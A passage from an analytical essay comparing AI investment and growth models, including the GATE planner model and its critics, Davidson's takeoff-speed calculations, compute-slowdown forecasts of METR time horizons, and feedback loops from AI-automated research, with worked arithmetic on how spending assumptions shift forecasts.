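If the investors' initial beliefs were accurate, half of all simulations would stop at the halfway point. Confidence in full automation would fall from 20% to zero in that half and rise to 40% in the other, which averages out at the original 20%. The model simulates only the half in which confidence rises, so it can show investors who start cautiously and spend more later, but never investors left with data centres they no longer want.

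A modeller could fix this by drawing the true path at random according to the planner's beliefs. The model already computes a separate plan for each set of paths that remain possible, so the change might not be very large.

Uncertainty about how much AI can automate lowers investment in the model. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance of full automation. This uncertainty and a research wedge of 10 together reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even after they also prevented workers from changing tasks, the economy grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

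### What economists object to

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it after revisions. He especially liked how it treats better software and better chips differently. He also pointed out that assuming a planner is less unrealistic than it sounds, because if markets were competitive and people could trade and insure against everything, markets would lead to the same investment as the planner, apart from research spillovers.

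Golub mainly suggested adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to the model, and measuring how each one changes the path of investment. Some of these distortions could be reasons for less AI, because companies also ignore harms such as political instability or losing control of weapons, which the research wedge leaves out. Potlogea and Ho accept that anyone arguing for more investment has to weigh these harms.

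Benzell and Fradkin are more critical of the planner because it collects all the gains from automation. Fradkin expects companies to invest too little in a technology with such wide uses, since they can't charge for most of the benefit. Racing could make them invest too much, but he guesses this effect is smaller. Benzell worries more about duplication, because several leading developers train similar AI models separately while the planner trains only one. He would divide the growth model's training figures by five. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would delay each level of capability by about a year, so duplication on this scale wouldn't explain much of the gap with actual spending.

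Using a planner who receives every benefit and never duplicates work is a choice about market structure, and it pushes investment up. *GATE* nonetheless defends the planner as a way to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices" about how AI markets will work.

Golub also questioned how the model treats running costs, since companies usually charge more per token for their largest AIs. The model assumes that a smaller AI has to reason for longer. If a task needs ten times as much training as an AI has had, running the AI on that task costs 100 times the minimum. This makes sense for hard tasks, but on easy ones the model leaves out the extra cost of running a larger AI. OpenAI charged at least 10 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. A planner who ignores that extra cost may train larger AIs than a company would want.

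Golub also objects to using a fixed number for how well AI and human work combine. AI that helps experts today might replace or manage them later, so the number could change during the simulation. The published paper lists this as a limitation, along with the model's lack of any new jobs for people.

Benzell thinks the single household is the most serious problem. Automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change total saving by running deficits. He had advised one of the developers to let users set the world's saving rate.

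A fixed saving rate would restrict AI investment severely. The world saves about 27% of its output, and replacing worn-out ordinary capital already takes nearly all of it, at $29 trillion a year. If the saving rate stayed at 27% and the planner put 24% of output into AI, only about $3 trillion would be left for ordinary capital, which would shrink by almost 6% in a year. But a fixed saving rate is open to the Lucas critique, because people might well save more if AI offered high returns. A modeller could instead run the model with total saving fixed at several different levels, and let investors decide how much of it goes to AI.

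Potlogea and Ho's general reply to their critics is that the criticism comes from both sides. Some AI researchers think the model is too cautious because, in the model, AI doesn't invent better technology outside computing and software can't improve explosively without very rapid economic growth. Criticism from both sides is a fair reason to doubt anyone who is certain about growth, but it does less to defend the investment results, because errors in opposite directions may not cancel out.

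### What a model with competing firms would need

A version of the model with companies instead of a planner would first need prices. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same job for $500 of computation. The planner counts a gain of $49,500. A company with no competitors could keep nearly all of that gain, but two companies with equally good systems might compete until the price was close to $500. Customers would then get almost all of the gain, and neither company would earn enough to pay for its training run.

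In the one-firm model with b = 0.5, spending is proportional to the square of the share of value that investors keep. If the planner's $25 trillion were right, investors who expected to keep 13% of the value would spend about $410 billion, which is what the four companies spent in 2025. This calculation is rough because it ignores adjustment costs and uses a guess for b, so 13% isn't an estimate of the real share. But it shows that incomplete capture could explain the entire gap, provided it reduces spending on chips and training as well as research.

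Each company would also need its own training run and its own algorithms, with some delay before rivals could copy them. The companies would all buy from the same chip makers, so a larger order from one would raise the price for the others.

Investors would also need an interest rate. The planner's preferences already imply one, through the formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used. With β at 5% and η at 1.45, consumption growth of 20% a year gives a real rate of 5 + 1.45 × 20 = 34%. Companies facing that rate would demand very quick returns and might reject long projects that looked worthwhile at 5%. *GATE* notes that including prices would also make the model easier to test, because researchers could compare its predictions early on with market prices, which reflect expectations about the future.

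The hardest part would be solving it. For the present model, that means finding one best plan. With five companies, the computer would have to find each company's best plan given the other four companies' plans, then repeat this until no company would change its plan. There might be several such outcomes. For example, all five might build quickly because each expects the others to, or all five might wait. The modeller would then need a reason to choose one outcome, and the choice could depend on what each company believes about its rivals.

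## How the investment assumption changes a forecast

Different assumptions about spending alone can lead two forecasters who agree about chips and algorithms to disagree by ten years about how long AI will take to go from doing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

### Crossing the same gap at different speeds

Davidson's central estimate of the effective FLOP gap between these two levels of AI is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of g per year, it takes ln(10,000)/g, or about 9.21/g, years to cross the gap.

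After recognition, Davidson expects FLOP per dollar to grow by 25% a year and algorithmic efficiency by 31%, for a total of 56%. His example with Cotra's rates uses 28% for each, which gives the same total. Every row of the table therefore has the same total rate of technical progress, and only spending differs.

| Growth of spending on the largest run | Growth of effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
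|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 9.21 / 0.56 = 16.4 |
| 28%, Cotra's rate | 84% | 9.21 / 0.84 = 11.0 |
| 97% for three years, then 22% | 153%, then 78% | 3.1 + 5.8 = 8.9 |
| 97% throughout | 153% | 9.21 / 1.53 = 6.0 |

The 97% is Davidson's rate after recognition, and 75 points of it come from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. In the third row, that share can grow only tenfold. A tenfold increase is 2.30 in natural logarithms, so it takes 2.30/0.75 = 3.1 years. By then, effective compute has grown by 3.1 × 1.53 = 4.7, which leaves 4.5 of the original 9.21. At 78% a year, the rest takes 5.8 years. (Davidson rounds the later growth rate up and gets about eight years in total.)

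If the largest training run's share of the world's AI computation can grow only tenfold, the speed of that growth does not affect how long it takes to cross the gap. The crossing takes 8.9 years whether the share grows by 55% or 450% a year, the two ends of Davidson's range, because both rates complete the tenfold increase before the crossing ends. Room for a hundredfold increase would save almost three years at his central rate. Forecasters therefore gain more from finding out how much of the world's AI computation the largest run already uses than from refining estimates of how fast developers could expand that share.

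Faster technical progress makes the spending assumption matter less. If FLOP per dollar grows at 40% a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, technology alone contributes 150% a year. Flat spending then takes 6.1 years to cross the gap and 97% growth takes 3.7, a difference of about two and a half years instead of ten. But developers pay for much of that technical progress with the same research budgets, so it probably wouldn't continue for six years if spending stayed flat.

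### What changes when AI does some of the research

These calculations leave out AI's own contribution to research, which Davidson's full simulation includes. According to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, with human investment alone, crossing the gap takes about 12 years in the simulation. This is longer than the simple arithmetic gives because the simulation includes more delays and bottlenecks. When AI also takes over part of research and production, the time falls to about five years.

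The effect is large because automation helps research in two ways. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Developers can also run far more AI systems than there were people doing the automated tasks. In Davidson's model, this could raise output another fourfold before the remaining human work limits it.

Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median time was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years for two reasons. He discarded inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

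The simulation assumes no delay between developing a system and using it, which is one reason Davidson's personal estimates include somewhat longer transitions than the simulation does.

### How much the investment settings matter

Davidson also varied one input at a time, from the value that made the transition slowest to the value that made it fastest. No investment growth rate was among the seven inputs he judged most important. He ranked the compute needed for full automation first and the effective FLOP gap second. The other five concern how well research can run in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how far the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far longer thinking can replace training.

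The simple arithmetic shows why the gap ranks above investment. With one order of magnitude of room, raising chip production growth from 10% to 40%, the range Davidson thought plausible, shortens the crossing time from 10.5 years to 7.2. Widening the gap from one order of magnitude to eight, also his range, lengthens the crossing time from 1.5 years to about 21.

However, changing one input at a time understates the effect of investment, because investors who become more optimistic will usually spend more on everything. If chip production grows half as fast as Davidson expects, the crossing takes 10.3 years. If weak investment also halves the growth of FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, it takes 17.7 years. Davidson allowed for this in the random simulations by making investment growth in different areas strongly correlated, but the ranking doesn't capture it.

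Investment also explains part of the top-ranked input's effect. If full automation needs relatively little compute, developers will reach the start of the gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap by buying or renting more chips. Davidson finds that transitions of less than a year come mostly from a small gap combined with plenty of room to expand the largest run, or from AI having already automated much of AI research.

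The ranking applies only to the length of the transition. A forecaster who wants the date of full automation needs a different comparison, and Davidson provides one with Cotra's forecast. Using the same distribution of training requirements, his model gives a median of 2043 and hers gives 2053. He attributes about two years of the difference in his central scenario to faster growth in spending, and about six to early AI systems speeding up research and the economy. (Other changes push his date later, so the contributions don't add up to the total.)

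The two-year effect is modest, but it comes from replacing one assumed spending path with another. The six years also depend on investment, because someone has to pay to run those early systems on research. Davidson's model simply moves the computation to research after recognition.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues examine what would happen to METR's time horizons if developers' computing budgets stopped growing so fast. Their model has two equations. With Y for the time horizon, A for algorithmic efficiency, C for training compute and E for experiment compute,

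Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−φ)

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. The second is the familiar research equation with experiment compute, E, in place of research spending, so steady growth in E makes A grow at (λ/φ) × g(E).

Both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew roughly exponentially up to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with some exponent γ. Assuming also that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, the growth of the time horizon is

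g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × g(research compute)

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. A forecaster who slowed training compute but left algorithmic progress on its old trend would get a much smaller effect. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI, which means algorithms contribute almost as much growth as training compute. Halving only the growth of training compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by 26%.

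For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029 to 2030 rate, and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The table gives the resulting delays compared with extending that trend.

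| Task length | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate of the time horizon halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives in 2030, while one due in 2032 arrives in 2036.

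OpenAI has revised its plans several times since then, so these dates are outdated, but its newer plan also implies a slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and $856 billion over the five years to 2030, with steady growth after 2026, its spending would grow about 1.65-fold a year, compared with a rough tripling in 2026. With FLOP per dollar growing at 40%, growth in the computation OpenAI can buy would fall from 150% a year to 90%, a drop of 40%. In the model, growth in the time horizon would fall by the same proportion, so a doubling that took four months would take nearly seven. The plan covers computing for customers as well as research, so OpenAI could protect its research budget by giving customers a smaller share.

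### Whether experiments really limit progress

The delays depend on the assumption that a shortage of experiment compute, not of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. The assumption also rules out a runaway improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips, so forecasters can't use the model to judge whether such an improvement might cancel out the slowdown.

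They tested the assumption by adding human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that rate while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A company that cut its computing budget might also hire fewer people, which would bring the effect back towards 50%.

AI systems doing research could change the result much more than human researchers could. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well humans and AI systems designed experiments on eight research problems, with a separate AI system writing the code for both. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results. This measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a continuous growth rate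 of 277% a year.

In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, doubling what a researcher gets from each experiment has the same effect as doubling the experiment compute. If the three-month doubling applied to research at leading developers, it would outweigh any likely slowdown in their budgets. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and gave each researcher a single chip. The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Large training experiments take weeks and leave fewer chances to learn from a mistake, so the advantage there could be smaller.

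The length of the forecast delays depends heavily on whether compute has diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that each increase in compute adds less than the last, as their comparison of model sizes weakly suggested, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The forecast also depends on a fixed ratio between past growth in compute and past growth in time horizons. The study used METR's seven-month doubling time, and METR has since measured faster growth. If growth in compute budgets didn't speed up by a similar proportion, something else has been improving time horizons, and the old ratio would overstate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth.

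### When better AI pays for better AI

Cunningham and colleagues trace how one improvement in AI leads to another. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed, and call this self-sustaining acceleration.

The central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, from more capable AI to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. Economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. A loop is as strong as the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if

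return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute is multiplied by 2.7. The product then exceeds one if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

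Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers little measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that each point now adds more than earlier ones did. They don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

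Even below the threshold, the loop magnifies the effect of investment. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.6. A permanent 10% increase in human research effort first improves algorithms by 10%. The better AI then adds another 6%, which leads to a further 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The loop would magnify a 10% cut in the same way. A forecast that leaves out the loop will understate the effect of both a boom and a funding crisis.

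Revenue from AI can pay for more chips and data, which creates further feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes these loops but don't estimate it. An estimate would require knowing, among other things, how much a developer's budget grows when its AI improves. Revenue is a poor guide to this because, as they point out, developers' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations. Investors might fund an improvement years before customers pay for it, or refuse to invest more after a disappointing one.

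The condition also assumes that additions to compute and data rise in proportion to output, which requires someone to keep reinvesting the same share of the proceeds. A company might prefer to keep the money, or competition might leave it with too little to reinvest.

AI could also get better at AI research without becoming much more useful to customers. Developers can quickly check whether code runs faster, but many jobs have no such test. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic progress could then accelerate without economic output doing the same. In that case, developers' revenue might not keep up with the cost of their research, and they would need investors to pay for progress that customers couldn't yet use.

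### The decision to automate research

Cunningham and colleagues model how useful AI could be for research, but not a developer's decision to automate its research, which they leave for future work. A developer has to decide how many chips to give the AI when those chips could serve customers or run experiments instead.

This decision affects the threshold. Under one of the paper's formulas, an extra index point raises research effort by the benefit to each unit of AI labour, which earlier studies put at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. To reach the 15% threshold, a developer would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. If it spent a tenth, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%.

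Nobody outside the companies knows this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute it devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share could have started near zero. The formula assumes that developers divide their budgets in the most cost-effective way, and they may still be learning what that is.

A developer that expects AI researchers to pay off would move chips to them and bring the threshold closer. A shortage of chips could work against this, because each chip used for research would then cost more in lost sales. A forecast that bases the speed of automation only on technical tests assumes that developers will fund it regardless of what else they could do with the chips.

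### Whether delayed spending leads to a later jump

Holding spending down may only delay growth in effective compute. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI computation and could use up to 10%. Chip production grows at 22% a year, and better chips and algorithms add 56%. If one developer expands early and reaches the 10% limit within five years, another that keeps its spending flat for those five years catches up during the sixth.

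In the sixth year, the first developer's effective compute grows about 2.2-fold and the second's grows about 65-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Both finish the year at the same level, but the second developer's faster growth would leave much less time to test each generation of AI before the next arrives.

A jump of this kind requires the chips to exist already. The second developer has to increase its spending about 37-fold in a year, which it could do only by taking over chips that others had bought. AI companies are now the main reason for building advanced chip capacity. If they all held back, manufacturers would produce fewer chips, and a developer trying to catch up would have fewer to take over.

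The example also assumes that algorithms keep improving while spending on the largest run stays flat. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a spending cut that included experiments would slow algorithmic progress, and a later surge in spending couldn't recover all the lost progress at once. A pause limited to large training runs allows a larger jump when it ends, because chip production and research continue in the meantime.

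*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that higher early spending can speed up later progress, which seems to conflict with this example. The model adds up three sources of capability on a logarithmic scale: spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has a fixed room for improvement, called an overhang. When total capability reaches a set level, AI takes over most cognitive work and developers use up the remaining room about a hundred times faster.

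Because that level is fixed, a developer that spends more money to reach it needs less software progress. That leaves more software progress for AI to make, and software is the source of progress that improves fastest in the model. A pause in software research has a similar effect, since developers would have to reach the same level with larger training runs.

A bigger training run also leaves the developer with a bigger computer on which to run copies of the new AI. In the model, spending 100 times as much produces an AI ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. The computer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies, but these do only about three times as much research because their work partly overlaps.

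If developers use up the room for spending three times as fast before the takeover, the peak speed of progress rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with them. The peak doubles only because of the assumption about copies, which may be a great overestimate, according to the post. The post also describes these speeds as illustrative, and its choice of settings is partly arbitrary.

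If AI takes a long time to reach the threshold, early spending doesn't change the peak speed, because developers would have reached the spending limit by then anyway. People would just have more years to study capable systems. The post is about short timelines, where the extra money changes how much software progress remains.

The example with two developers compares the speed of growth before AI can do everything, when unused room for spending is dangerous, whereas the illustrative model is about peak growth after AI has taken over most cognitive work, when unused room for better software matters more. Early spending can therefore make growth smoother in the first period and faster in the second.

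A commenter on the post objects that the room for spending isn't fixed, because the world keeps making more AI chips. That strengthens the case for expanding early, since a developer that waits will find more chips to buy. The post's author also tried faster spending growth in Davidson's model and found a higher peak speed, but cautions that this isn't enough to show the simpler model is right. The post also leaves out the safety research that people could do if AI arrived later.

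In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives a reason to expect a sudden shift of resources only after a fast transition. Suppose AI systems double their own research output. The next doubling would then take half as long if it needed the same amount of work, but it will probably need more because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling can therefore at most double the pace of progress, unless developers also move more chips into research. Davidson thinks they would already have moved those chips if the transition had taken decades.

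### Which way each error pushes a forecast

A wrong starting level of spending usually causes the smallest error in a forecast. If a forecaster has the growth rates right but starts with half the true spending, every date comes out too late by ln 2 / g, where g is the continuous growth rate of effective compute. The delay is about ten months when g is 84% a year and five months when it is 153%. Starting with double the true spending makes every date too early by the same amount.

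A wrong spending ceiling matters far more once spending reaches it. Ceilings of $5 billion and $1 trillion for the largest training run differ by a factor of 200. Chips and algorithms improving at 56% a year would take about nine and a half years to make up that difference. A ceiling set too low makes the forecast too late if developers would have reached it before the milestone.

The effect of misdating recognition fades if the room for expansion is limited. Suppose recognition comes a year later than the forecaster expected, and spending grows at 20% during that year instead of 97%. If the largest run's share could have kept growing, later milestones arrive about six months late. If the share soon reaches its limit either way, they arrive only about nine days late, because the only lasting loss is a slightly smaller supply of chips. These estimates again leave out AI's contribution to research.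 Late recognition can also shorten the transition from partial to full automation, because more room for expansion remains when the transition begins.

If a forecaster expects investors to stop increasing their budgets in 2028, but they continue until 2030, the forecast will date later milestones too late. The error grows with the size of the expected slowdown, and it persists unless forecast and actual spending eventually reach the same level.

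A forecast that leaves out feedback underestimates progress if AI succeeds, because it omits AI's own research and the revenue that pays for more chips. It overestimates progress if AI disappoints, since investors may cut their budgets and slow progress further. Adding feedback could move the median either way, but leaving it out makes the range of outcomes too narrow. Changes in chip prices weaken both effects, because a dollar buys fewer chips in a boom and more in a slump.

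The direction of the error is harder to predict when a forecast leaves out how investment responds to policy. If a tax raised the price of computation by 20%, a forecaster who held the budget fixed would expect a training run 17% smaller. In the one-firm model, the run would be 31% smaller, so the forecaster would understate the effect of the tax. But a company might avoid the tax by building abroad, and then the fixed budget would overstate its effect. Rules that keep each model in use for longer could even raise spending.

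Treating the inputs as independent makes extreme outcomes look too unlikely. Suppose spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency are each equally likely to grow at 14% or 42% a year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them grow slowly, and the gap takes 22 years to cross, is one in eight. If investors' confidence determines all three, the chance is one in two. The chance that all three grow quickly, and the gap takes just over seven years to cross, also rises from one in eight to one in two.

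The direction of the error is clearer when a forecaster asks what happens if spending slows. If the forecaster assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving on their old trends, the predicted delay will be too short, because tighter budgets would slow those improvements too. Some links between the inputs have the opposite effect, though. For example, cheaper chips can lead a developer short of data to spend less.
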